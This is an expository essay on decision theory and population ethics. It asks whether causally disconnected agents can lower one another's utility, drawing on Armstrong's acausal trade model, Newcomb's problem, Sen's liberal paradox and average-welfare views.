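# Utility That Distant Agents Can Lower: Harm, Trade and Threats Without Causal Contact

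## Utility, separation and decisions made without contact

An agent can care about what happens in places that it can never affect or hear from. Suppose the members of one civilisation hate suffering wherever it occurs. Another civilisation, so far away that no signal will ever pass between the two, wants to build on as large a scale as it can. Its builders breed animals for hauling, and the animals suffer badly, although nobody there wants them to. Every new building site makes the world worse by the first civilisation's standards.

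Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how this should affect what either civilisation does. One natural answer is that it shouldn't, because neither can reach the other. Other writers hold that the builders have their own reason to spare the animals, that the two civilisations can bargain without communicating, or that the compassionate civilisation's wide concern exposes it to extortion by anyone who wants something from it. Stating any of these answers precisely requires a technical sense of "utility" and some decision theory.

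### Preference and welfare

A utility function assigns a number to every possible history of the world, where a history covers all times and all places. One history gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. Suppose that the world has two regions, and write a history as a pair (a, b), with a standing for everything that happens here and b for everything that happens there. An agent who lives here can choose only among the a's, but its utility function u(a, b) still has b as an input. If u(a, b′) is lower than u(a, b), then whoever brings about b′ instead of b has lowered the agent's utility without touching anything on the agent's side of the divide. (Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who has written a series of essays on such cases, describes a utility function that is open to this as having a "negative side".)

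Agents also have to choose under uncertainty, and a ranking alone is not enough for that. In expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in 1944, the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and unit of the utility function are arbitrary, so if u represents an agent's preferences over gambles, au + b does too, for any constants a and b with a greater than zero. Ratios between utility differences are the same on every such scale. If the step from one history to another matters twice as much as some other step on one scale, it does so on all of them. Because the zero is arbitrary, a single utility value cannot distinguish harm from benefit, and saying that an agent has lost utility always means comparing one history with another. The theory also provides no way to compare one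 agent's units with another's.

Utility here represents an agent's preferences, not how well her life is going, although the word suggests wellbeing. Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean an object's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure, which the philosopher John Broome (1991), in *Utility*, describes as a specialised version of the word's ordinary sense, usefulness. Economists later used the word both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents her preferences, and Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, blames this double use for mistakes. Someone might prefer one certain hour of a good thing to an even chance of two hours or none. Her utility function will then give the certain hour a higher value, even though both options carry the same expected amount of the good thing. Her utility therefore need not track the amount of good she gets.

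The gap widens when an agent's preferences reach beyond her own life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines meeting a stranger with what doctors believe is a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger recovers. The corrected 1987 reprint adds that Parfit doesn't know about the recovery. Some philosophers think that fulfilling any of a person's desires makes her life go better, which implies that the recovery is good for Parfit. He finds this implausible and rejects the view. Chris Heathwood stresses in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that fulfilling a desire in this sense requires only that the desired thing happens, not that the person feels fulfilled.

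Parfit considers a narrower theory on which only desires about one's own life count, and he tests it on an exile who can no longer communicate with his children. On this theory, the exile's life has not gone worse if an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it. But if the children's lives go badly because of how he raised them, his life has gone worse even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not one. Heathwood doubts that this is the right restriction, since a devoted supporter's life seems to go better when her team wins, even though the match is not about her life. He reports that philosophers still have no agreed solution to this problem of remote desires.

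The dispute is only about welfare. On any theory of a good life, the stranger's recovery raises the well-wisher's utility because she preferred the history in which the stranger recovers. Similarly, the suffering of the builders' animals lowers the utility of the compassionate civilisation's members, even if their own lives are as pleasant as ever and, at least on Parfit's narrower theory, they lose no welfare.

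### Out of reach

Two agents are causally disconnected when neither can affect, observe or send a message to the other. Distance can cause this. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can influence only its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the event could reach. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, two civilisations that are far enough apart will never exchange a signal.

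Quantum mechanics may supply another kind of separation. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, and once two branches have separated, people in one have no practical way of influencing people in the other. Two prisoners in separate cells are a more ordinary case. They may meet again later, but neither can communicate with the other while choosing. For a single choice, the cell wall separates them as effectively as the cosmic horizon would, provided that nothing done on one side affects the other until both have acted. An ancestor and a descendant do not fit the definition, because the ancestor can affect the descendant, though not the reverse.

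Complete separation removes the usual means of sustaining cooperation. Neither party can inspect what the other has done, punish a breach or build a reputation, and often neither can be sure that the other exists. The compassionate civilisation would have to use what it knows about how civilisations arise to estimate how likely it is that builders exist somewhere and what they are probably like.

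People care about some beings who are nearly as remote as agents beyond causal contact. They care about famines in countries they will never visit, and about the victims of medieval plagues, whom no one can now help. A reader may be dismayed to learn that looters have smashed an ancient statue, even while other reports claim that the statue never existed. A sceptic can reply that most of these cases involve some contact, since a donor can send money to famine victims and the dead left records. Parfit's exile is a harder case for the sceptic. The exile can do nothing for his children and will never have news of them, but he still wants their lives to go well. He once knew them, so there was some contact, but his concern does not depend on any contact still to come. Parfit also remarks that no one thinks people would be justified in caring less about the effects of their acts by some percentage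 for each yard of distance.

These examples show that preferences about unreachable things are common. They do not settle how strong such preferences are or whether an agent would be wise to have them.

### Choosing when another chooses alike

If neither civilisation can affect the other, it is hard to see how the existence of one could matter to the other's choice. Discussions of this question usually start with two puzzles about agents whose decisions match although neither causes the other.

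*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. Each must cooperate or defect. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but both know that they reason the same way.

| | The twin cooperates | The twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
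| **The agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The agent gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the twin does. But if the twins reason alike, they will make the same choice. Each then gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the companion puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and beside it is an opaque box. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has since gone. Should the agent take only the opaque box, or both? In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking only the opaque one.

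David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In both, the agent can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and she may also receive a million, though nothing she does now affects whether she receives it. The million comes only if some process that could serve to predict her choice indicates that she leaves the thousand. That process is the predictor's reasoning in Newcomb's problem and the other prisoner's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, since the best way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of her in the same predicament and watch. Later critics have questioned whether this holds for every prisoner's dilemma, because so much depends on what the prisoners know about each other, but the twins know enough for the argument to apply. Lewis adds that the prediction can happen before,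 during or after the choice, so long as the agent cannot influence it.

Distance in space matters as little as distance in time. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, John Leslie (1991) imagines a symmetric, deterministic universe in which every person has an exact double in the other half. When he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills one too. He does not cause the second death, as he says, but by deciding to throw he can be certain that it will occur.

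Three families of decision theory differ over what to make of such cases.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. She can't influence the twin's choice or the contents of the box, so she treats them as fixed and defects or takes both boxes, which gains her $1,000 either way. Lewis held this view and thought it right however alike the two prisoners are and however sure they are of it. A causal decision theorist can accept that people who take one box end up richer. The standard defence is that the predictor has set out to reward irrationality. She would also bind herself to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box, whereas binding herself afterwards would not.

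Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how the world is. If she learned that she had taken only the opaque box, she would be 99 per cent confident of finding a million dollars in it, so her expectation would be $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both boxes, it would be $11,000. She therefore takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin, because each one's decision is evidence about the other's, although neither causes the other. This correlation can be very weak and still favour cooperation. If she thinks that the other's choice will match hers with probability p whichever way she chooses, cooperating has the higher expectation when p × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000, which is when p is above 0.5005. Lewis worked out this threshold to show that even quite a poor replica, such as another ordinary person,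 is enough for the two ways of reasoning to lead to different choices. The proposal known as evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this idea to distant civilisations.

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a procedure, and asks which output would be best given that everything that computes or predicts the procedure will give the same result. Two working calculators far apart both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. She regards her twin, or an accurate predictor's model of her, as a second calculator, and therefore cooperates and takes one box. FDT differs from EDT when an action and an outcome are merely correlated. Suppose that an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself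 is harmless. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist refrains from smoking, because taking it up would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion neither computes nor predicts her decision, and she would have it or not whatever she concluded. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009, is similar to FDT. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything, where a policy is a rule for what to do on each observation she might make. Like a functional decision theorist, she cooperates with her twin and takes one box.

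Unlike twins, who want corresponding things and reason identically, the compassionate civilisation and the builders have different aims, but some theorists think they could still reach a deal. Stuart Armstrong's *"Fully" acausal trade* (2019) defines acausal trade as a deal between two agents that cannot interact causally. Each does something the other wants because it predicts that the other will reciprocate.

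## Which utility functions others can lower from a distance

A deal of this kind is possible only if something one agent does on its own side matters to the other. Armstrong had studied this two years earlier in a series of posts, *Acausal trade* (2017), using a model simple enough to test one utility function at a time.

### Agents in separate rooms

There are N rooms. Room i contains an agent with probability pᵢ, and that agent tries to maximise a utility function uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, but its utility function can depend on what happens in all of them. This extends the earlier function u(a, b) from two regions to N. The agents never interact. None can be sure that any other exists, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want.

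An agent in this position can never find out whether its utility has been lowered, so it has to work with expectations. Suppose the agent in room 1 cares about suffering wherever it occurs, and thinks there is a 10% chance that room 2 contains builders whose animals undergo 50 units of suffering. This possibility lowers its expected utility by 5 units, although its actual utility is either 50 units lower or unchanged.

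Armstrong makes three simplifying assumptions. First, N is finite, because there is no agreed way to rank histories with infinitely many disconnected parts. Second, one unit of u₁ counts for as much as one unit of u₂, so a fair deal benefits both agents equally. Third, agents owe nothing to the agents they might have been. If a coin toss before your birth could have made you value green things instead of staples, you still have no duty to make anything green. He warns that dropping this last assumption could change the theory radically, perhaps so much that every agent would maximise one shared function.

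The second and third assumptions matter mainly for bargaining, but the first matters even for whether a stranger can do harm. If infinitely many rooms contained the same amount of suffering, the total would be infinite whatever one more stranger did, so it would be unclear in what sense that stranger had made things worse.

### Negative sides and opposed utilities

Armstrong defines a utility function as having a negative side if someone causally disconnected can act to decrease its value. This definition leaves open what counts as a decrease. Under the simplest comparison, with an empty room, u₁ has a negative side if some way of filling room 2 makes u₁ lower than it would be with room 2 empty and everything else the same. Other defaults are possible and give different answers.

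A distant stranger can be useless to an agent, or even a rival, without being able to lower the agent's utility. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld imagines two universes, one ruled by a queen who wants only paperclips and the other by a king who wants only staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. Any steel the king made into paperclips would lower his utility by exactly as much as it raised hers, so they have nothing to gain from cooperating. But when he turns all of his steel into staples, the queen has as many paperclips as she would if his universe were empty.

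Armstrong calls two utility functions U and V opposed when each agent would rather a trading partner maximise nothing than maximise some mix aU + bV, where a and b are the weights the partner gives them. The queen and the king are not opposed, because she would be happy for him to maximise a mix, which might bring her some paperclips and could not take any away. Armstrong's examples of opposed pairs are an agent who wants more green and one who wants less, and an agent who values human flourishing and one who values human suffering. He thinks a milder version of the second pair is more realistic, in which both agents value flourishing but one uses the word for a condition the other would call suffering.

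If two utility functions are opposed, at least one of them has a negative side. Armstrong states this without proof, but the proof is short. Suppose that neither U nor V has a negative side. Then whatever a partner does in its room, U and V are each at least as high as they would be if the room were empty. This includes the case where the partner maximises aU + bV, so neither agent has reason to prefer an idle partner, and the two functions are not opposed.

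Taken literally, the definition implies the stronger claim that both U and V have a negative side. If U's owner strictly prefers an idle partner to one who maximises some mix of U and V, then maximising that mix must push U below its value with an idle partner. The same reasoning applies to V. The two agents must object to different mixes, though, because an act that lowered both U and V below their values with an idle partner could not maximise aU + bV. Staying idle would give a higher sum.

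The two agents who disagree about green show why Armstrong might still claim only "at least one". Suppose room 2 starts with ten patches of moss. A stranger who paints thirty more things green raises the first agent's utility by 30 and lowers the second's by 30, while a stranger who scrapes off the moss lowers the first's by 10 and raises the second's by 10. Both functions therefore have a negative side. If the room starts with nothing green, strangers can lower only the second agent's utility. The pair then counts as opposed only if "prefer" covers an agent who merely has nothing to gain from a partner's efforts, and on that looser reading one negative side is enough.

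An agent can also lower another's utility when their utility functions are not opposed. Suppose the builders can put up 100 buildings using animals, causing 60 units of suffering, or 90 buildings using machines, causing none. Their utility is the number of buildings, and the compassionate civilisation's is minus the amount of suffering. A partner who gave equal weight to both would use machines, because the two utilities would then sum to 90 rather than 40. The builders would much prefer this partner to an idle one, and the compassionate civilisation would lose nothing by it, so the two functions are not opposed. Yet builders who care only about buildings will use animals, and as a side effect the compassionate civilisation's utility will be 60 units lower.

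### Staples, suffering, averages and tunes

The table compares five utility functions that an agent in room 1 might have. Each row gives the function's value when room 2 is empty and its value after a stranger there has acted. A utility function is separable if it is the sum of a part that depends only on local events and a part that depends only on distant ones. In that case, a stranger's acts can't change how much the agent's own acts add to the agent's utility.

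| What the function measures | What the stranger does | Room 2 empty | After the stranger acts | Negative side? | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staples | Makes 5, where the agent has made 10 | 10 | 15 | No | Yes |
| Minus the amount of suffering | Causes 60 units | 0 | −60 | Yes | Yes |
| Average welfare | Adds 10 people at level 6 to the agent's 10 at level 8 | 8 | 7 | Yes | No |
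| Number of different tunes | Writes 10, of which 4 are also among the agent's 10 | 10 | 16 | No | No |
| Number of staples in the agent's own room | Makes 5 | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |

If an agent's utility is the number of staples that exist, the worst a distant stranger can do is make none. Armstrong considers utility functions of this kind particularly easy to trade with, because a stranger can help simply by making more of the thing counted. He includes functions that add up everyone's welfare, like the total utilitarian's. But total welfare differs from a count of staples if a life can have negative welfare, because a stranger could then lower the total by creating such lives.

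For an agent who only minds suffering, no region of space can be better than an empty one. A stranger can raise this agent's utility only by relieving existing suffering, say among wild animals. How much the stranger can lower it is limited only by the size of the region and what is in it.

An average can fall even when nobody has a bad life, as in the third row of the table. The ten newcomers are at level 6, which may be very good, and they lower the average only because the agent's own people are at level 8. If the newcomers were at level 9, the average would rise to 8.5. So a well-meaning stranger who creates happy people may raise or lower this agent's utility, depending on how well off people are in rooms the stranger can't see. The effect also depends on how many people the stranger creates. With 990 newcomers at level 6, the average drops to 6.02, and the agent's success in its own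 room hardly affects it. Armstrong thinks that agents with such functions are almost impossible to trade with, and that it is best for these functions if only one agent maximises them. Because the average is not separable, distant populations can also change what the agent should do at home.

A stranger never lowers the utility of the agent who counts different tunes. In the table, this agent's total rises from 10 to 16. Its own work is now worth less, because ten tunes would have existed even if it had written nothing. It has therefore added six to the total, where it would have added ten in an otherwise empty world. This smaller contribution is not a negative side, because the agent only wants the tunes to exist. An agent who wanted to be the only one to have written its tunes would have a negative side, since a stranger could lower its utility by writing the same tune.

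Armstrong's example is a function that counts unique flourishing humans and discounts identical copies, which become likely once the number of humans is very large. He adds that functions with diminishing returns respond differently to uncertainty about how many agents exist. If every staple counts, a one per cent chance of 100 rooms with ten staples each is worth ten staples in expectation, the same as one such room for certain. If only distinct tunes count, a one per cent chance of 100 rooms that all contain the same ten tunes is worth a tenth of a tune, whereas one such room for certain is worth ten.

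Oesterheld describes a more extreme case, a civilisation of mathematicians who want there to be as much interesting mathematical knowledge as possible. Once one of them knows a theorem, reproducing it elsewhere adds nothing. They are also better at mathematics than anyone else, so a stranger is unlikely to prove anything that they would have missed. His point is that there is hardly any way to help them. There is no way to harm them from a distance either, because a stranger's ignorance does not subtract from what they know. (Oesterheld has to assume a finite universe here, since in an infinite one every theorem might already be known to some mind that chance had thrown together.)

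An agent whose utility function covers only its own room is completely insulated from distant agents, as the last row of the table shows. A function can also insulate an agent without being limited to a room. Armstrong considers an agent whose utility is the size of a network, counted in nodes, provided that each node has a name and they all know one another's names. A distant agent can build a second network, but its nodes will never learn the names in the first, so it adds nothing to the count.

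Oesterheld's Namuhs have art, trade, humour and an advanced understanding of decision theory, but they care only about fellow Namuhs, and simulations don't count. Their bodies need slightly different laws of physics from ours, so no Namuh could exist in our part of the world, and nothing we do can be good or bad by their standards. If they instead cared about every conscious being and merely believed that very few species are conscious, humans might count as conscious, and our choices could then make things better or worse for the Namuhs.

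### Concern that varies with distance

Oesterheld's proposal about cooperation between distant agents requires, among other things, that they care about other parts of the multiverse. (He uses "multiverse" for any world large enough to hold many agents out of each other's reach, including a single infinite universe.) If an agent is indifferent to everything outside its own region, nobody elsewhere can benefit or harm it. An agent must therefore care about distant events for its utility function to have a negative side, but this is not sufficient, since the staple counter also cares about them and its utility function has no negative side.

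Oesterheld expects some agents to fail this condition, either because they are egoists or because they find the idea of other universes absurd. He finds it hard to tell whether the second group disbelieves in other universes or just doesn't care about them, because the belief makes no testable prediction. But someone who has never thought about distant civilisations may still have preferences that apply to them. Others can frustrate those preferences, and Oesterheld argues that they can also serve them, even if she could never do anything in return.

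Oesterheld infers from charitable giving that most people have some altruism, but that it weakens with distance. Most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes to more cost-effective ones in poor countries. (Peter Singer made the pond comparison in 1972.)

This is partly reasonable, but donations are a poor guide to how someone ranks whole histories of the world. A donor has to give something up, and she may doubt that her money will arrive or do any good. She can prefer that distant strangers not suffer without giving anything up. Caring less about distant events also doesn't remove the negative part of an agent's utility function. If an agent gives distant suffering one per cent of the weight of local suffering, but there is a thousand times as much of it, distant suffering still counts ten times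 as much in total.

Distance may also change what people want, not only how much they want it. Oesterheld calls our preferences about nearby things near values and those about remote things far values. Many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their daughter started smoking it regularly, but strangers smoking it in another galaxy would not violate any of their far values. To know which distant acts lower someone's utility, we therefore have to look at her far values, since her reactions to her family and neighbours may mislead us.

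Oesterheld bases this distinction on construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to the theory, people think concretely about things that are close in time, space, social relation or likelihood, and abstractly about things that are remote. Abstract thinking tends to make them give more weight to how desirable an outcome is and less to how feasible it is, so their moral views have more influence. But their attitudes to remote things are generally weaker, and one study found that they are more relativist when judging the acts of extraterrestrials and of people from other cultures. If someone condemns a practice among her neighbours but doesn't mind it among extraterrestrials, distant agents can lower her utility less than her opinions about her neighbours suggest.

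It is uncertain how far any of this extends. Oesterheld acknowledges there is little research on how people think about alien civilisations, so he extrapolates from more ordinary kinds of distance. He also thinks the theory probably applies to other evolved species of human-level intelligence. Any animal has to deal with its immediate surroundings, and a species that builds a civilisation also has to plan for distant things, so it will plausibly develop both ways of thinking. This seems a sensible guess, though it is based on only one species.

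Oesterheld is undecided about whether the difference between near and far values would survive reflection. It may be a bias, since someone who thinks about remote suffering only in the abstract may be failing to imagine it properly. If she imagined it in detail, she might mind it as much as suffering next door, and it would then lower her utility more than it now appears to. On the other hand, people who consider a question from a distance seem less bound by their first reactions, and some of the moral arguments that Oesterheld finds legitimate work by making us think abstractly. He also notes that many agents might not want anyone else to correct their values in this way.

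Suffering is not the only thing that people mind at a distance. Oesterheld observes that many people who avoid lying also strongly dislike it when others lie, and that most people want there to be fewer murders as well as not committing any themselves. Any distant liar can lower the utility of a person who ranks histories partly by how few lies are told in them, but no stranger can affect the concern of a person who thinks only that she herself must not lie. Both people may still follow the same rule against lying all their lives.

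### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people's affairs cause trouble among neighbours too. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from a common complaint about majority rule. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white. You should also be free to sleep on your back or your belly, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to have a view. Sen proved that even a very weak guarantee of this kind can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the preferred outcome higher.

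Sen's example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and thinks it a waste if nobody does. Suppose that each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book or it goes unread. Society must then follow Lewd's preference in ranking "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and Prude's in ranking "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". "Lewd reads" therefore ranks above "Prude reads", even though both men prefer that Prude read it. Sen's theorem generalises this. No rule for social choice that works for every possible set of preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

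If we take nobody reading the book as the default, Prude's utility function has something like a negative side, since Lewd can make things worse for him by reading it in private. Lewd's has no negative side, because Prude's reading the book can only please him.

An example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard is closer to Armstrong's rooms, because each person controls their own house. Alice likes blue and hates red, and Bob likes green and hates yellow. They dislike each other so much that each cares more about spoiling the other's house than about the colour of their own. Each gets one point if their own house is the colour they like and two if their neighbour's house is the colour the neighbour hates.

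| | Bob paints his house yellow | Bob paints his house green |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice paints hers red** | 2 each | Alice 0, Bob 3 |
| **Alice paints hers blue** | Alice 3, Bob 0 | 1 each |

Alice gets one more point by painting her house blue, whatever Bob does, and Bob likewise gets one more by painting his green. So Alice paints hers blue, Bob paints his green, and each gets one point, although both would have preferred red and yellow. The psychological twins face the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma.

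Julian Blau proved in 1975 that Sen's paradox can arise only if people have nosy preferences, but some nosiness is harmless. If Alice and Bob gave two points to their own house and one to their neighbour's, free choice would bring them two points each, and red and yellow houses only one. The conflict appears when they care more about each other's houses than their own. Similarly, the compassionate civilisation may well care more about what happens beyond its reach, if there is far more suffering there than within it. The science website Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who describe and understand the same events in different terms, so seeing the world differently does not remove the problem.

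In both Sen's cases and Armstrong's model, one agent's utility depends on something that another agent controls. But Sen asks how a society should rank the outcomes, and a society might overrule Lewd. Agents in disconnected rooms belong to no common society that could overrule them, and each has complete control over its own room, whether or not it has any right to it. Several of Sen's critics think liberty consists in this sort of control, and that he was wrong to define it by a social ranking.

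Neighbours can also make contracts. Prude could promise to read the book on condition that Lewd does not, and Alice and Bob could agree to paint their houses red and yellow. Gibbard weakened Sen's liberal condition to allow for such agreements, and showed that the weaker version is consistent with the Pareto principle. Alice can look out of her window to check whether Bob has kept his side. Disconnected agents can't observe each other, so whatever takes the place of a contract has to come from their reasoning about each other.

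Pink walls bother only people who have opinions about them, but the builders' animals suffer whether or not anyone far away has a view about it. Sen suggested that liberty may depend in the end on people's coming to respect each other's personal choices. That is good advice for someone who minds how her neighbour sleeps. It would also suit a civilisation that merely disliked the colour of the builders' roofs, but it is much less persuasive as advice to the compassionate civilisation. Both civilisations have a negative side, and Armstrong's definition applies to them in exactly the same way.

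## The view that distant harm gives no reason to act differently

If the compassionate civilisation becomes convinced that the builders exist and are working their animals hard, it will conclude that the world is worse, by its standards, than it had hoped. A causal decision theorist would say that its members have something to regret but no reason to act differently. The theorist would add that the builders gain nothing by sparing their animals for the sake of a civilisation they can never meet.

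### Why the ranking of options stays the same

A separable utility function has the form u(a, b) = f(a) + g(b), with f for the local part and g for the distant part. To evaluate an act under CDT, the agent weights each possible b by its probability. Nothing she does can affect b, so she uses the same probabilities P(b) for every act. The expected utility of an act that leads to a is therefore

f(a) + Σ P(b) g(b).

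The sum on the right is the same for every act, so it cancels when she compares a with a′, leaving f(a) − f(a′). If she is unsure what her act will lead to at home, the expected value of f replaces f(a), and the distant term still cancels.

Suppose the compassionate civilisation can fund one of two health programmes, the first of which would leave 20 units of suffering at home and the second 30. The two options are worth −20 and −30 if there are no builders, −80 and −90 if there are builders who cause 60 units of suffering, and −26 and −36 if there is a 10% chance of such builders. The first programme is better by 10 in each case, because the distant harm only moves the zero of the utility function, lowering both options by the same amount. The civilisation can therefore choose without estimating how likely the builders are.

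Population ethicists use a similar condition. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls a ranking of populations separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, adding Z to both X and Y never changes which is better. If Z is everyone beyond the cosmic horizon, someone with a separable ranking can ignore them when comparing X with Y. Any ranking that assigns a value to each person's welfare and adds up the results is separable, and total utilitarianism is the simplest example.

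The distant term cancels only if utility itself is a sum across regions, and it isn't enough that amounts of suffering add up. Suppose an agent's utility is minus the square of the total suffering, so that each further unit is worse than the last. She can choose a safe policy that leaves 10 units at home, or a risky one with equal chances of leaving 0 or 19. If there is no suffering elsewhere, the safe policy is better, with an expected utility of −100 against −180.5. If there are 100 units elsewhere, the risky policy is better, with −12,080.5 against −12,100. This agent would still choose less suffering over more whenever the outcomes were certain, but distant suffering can change which risks she should take.

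### The dominance argument

The builders in the earlier example can choose between 100 buildings with animals and 90 with machines. Suppose they value buildings anywhere, including in the compassionate civilisation. That civilisation could put up 30 buildings it has no use for, but this would take resources that could otherwise relieve 20 units of suffering at home.

| | The compassionate civilisation builds nothing | The compassionate civilisation puts up 30 buildings |
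|---|---|---|
| **The builders use animals** | Builders 100, compassionate civilisation −60 | Builders 130, compassionate civilisation −80 |
| **The builders use machines** | Builders 90, compassionate civilisation 0 | Builders 120, compassionate civilisation −20 |

Both civilisations would prefer the builders to use machines and the compassionate civilisation to put up 30 extra buildings, rather than the builders using animals and the compassionate civilisation putting up none. But the builders get ten more buildings by using animals, and the compassionate civilisation avoids 20 units of suffering by building nothing. Each of these options is dominant, meaning that it is better for the civilisation choosing it whatever the other does. When utilities are separable, an act that is better than another given one set of distant events is better given any other set.

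Lewis's argument for betraying one's fellow prisoner has the same form. An imaginary onlooker can see both regions and wants the builders to have as many buildings as possible. She would advise them to use animals whether or not she saw the compassionate civilisation putting up buildings. The builders can't hear her, but they know what she would say, and it is hard to see why they should do anything else.

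Lewis points out that prisoners' dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", so this is not just a quirk of far-fetched examples. Evidential decision theorists also betray when the other prisoner's choice is too weakly correlated with their own. With the numbers in the table, an evidential decision theorist among the builders would use animals unless she thought the probability that the two civilisations would choose alike was above two-thirds.

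Leslie thinks the dominance argument goes wrong by treating the two choices as disconnected. He imagines a prisoner facing an actor who tries to copy whatever the prisoner does and nearly always succeeds. If both confess, the prisoner gains a thousand minutes of freedom, and if neither does, a million. Confessing would be foolish because the actor would almost certainly confess too, even though confessing earns an extra thousand minutes whatever the actor does. Leslie concludes that confessing would be just as foolish against an accurate replica. The replica's choice matches the prisoner's without being caused by it, and Leslie argues that such "quasi-causation" is as good as causation for guaranteeing that something happens.

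A causal decision theorist can agree about the actor. He confesses because the prisoner does, whereas the replica would have made the same choice whatever the prisoner did. The example shows that dominance reasoning fails when one choice influences the other, which the causal theorist already accepts. She and Leslie disagree about whether it also fails when the choices merely match, and the example doesn't show that it does.

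In everyday life, people often cooperate in prisoners' dilemmas because they expect to meet again. *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022) uses results from game theory to argue that an agent should take one box if Newcomb's problem recurs indefinitely and both if it arises only once. But repetition helps only players who can respond to each other's earlier moves, and the two civilisations cannot do this however many choices they make.

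None of this requires the builders to be selfish. Their acts cause the animals' suffering, and if they cared about the animals, or about whether strangers get what they want, they would count that suffering as a reason not to use the animals. CDT excludes only the further reason that they might get something in return for sparing them.

### When distant facts still matter

If utility isn't separable, even an agent that follows CDT can need to know about places it can't affect. Suppose an agent's utility is the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives. It can found a settlement of ten people, each at welfare level 5, and the only other people are 100 strangers beyond its reach. If the strangers are at level 8, founding the settlement lowers the average from 8 to 850/110, or about 7.73, so the agent shouldn't do it. If they are at level 2, founding it raises the average from 2 to 250/110,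 or about 2.27, so the agent should. If the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely, it should be indifferent, because the possible gain and loss are the same size.

A distant harm can then change what the agent ought to do. If a tyrant had reduced the strangers from level 8 to level 2, the agent would have a reason to create ten people it otherwise should not create.

Adding n people at level w to N people whose average is A changes the average by n(w − A)/(N + n). The change is good if w is above A and bad if w is below A, and its size shrinks as N grows. With a million strangers at level 8, the settlement lowers the average by 0.00003. When N is that large, the denominator is nearly the same for all of the agent's options, so the agent can rank them by adding up how far each new person would be above or below A, and it needs to know little about the strangers beyond their average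 welfare.

Even so, the agent has no reason to spare or reward anyone because of what they might do for it. It treats the strangers' welfare as a fact to plan around and does not expect its choice to affect how they behave.

### The Egyptology objection

Many philosophers think this dependence on distant people counts against average views. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) traces the objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and its usual example, the ancient Egyptians, to Parfit. If there were many Egyptians and they were very well off, they raise average welfare across all of history, so a child born today with a good life may lower it. In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) describes the absurd result that new discoveries in Egyptology could reveal that a life we thought made the world better makes it worse.

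Grill defends a version of the average view that avoids this. He divides history into periods, such as years, takes the average lifetime welfare of the people born in each, and adds up the averages. Suppose the 100 strangers were all born in one year in ancient Egypt, and the ten settlers are the only people born this year. Founding the settlement then adds 5 to the total whether the Egyptians were at level 8 or level 2.

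This removes the dependence on other periods but not on other places. Tarsney and colleagues imagine a woman in ancient Mesoamerica deciding whether to have a child. Egyptians born in the same year count towards her child's average, although she has no way of reaching them or learning anything about them. The same goes for aliens in galaxies too far away for us to communicate with. Also, according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of two events if no signal could pass between the events, so Grill's view might rank the same two populations differently depending on how fast the observer was moving.

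Tarsney and colleagues consider another problem with Grill's view decisive. Suppose two people with lifetime welfare of 21 and 31 are born in one period, and a person with 11 is born in the next. The average welfare in the two periods is 26 and 11, for a total of 37. If all three people were worse off by one, and the person who had 21 were born in the second period instead, the averages would be 30 and 15, for a total of 45. On Grill's view this is an improvement, although everyone is worse off.

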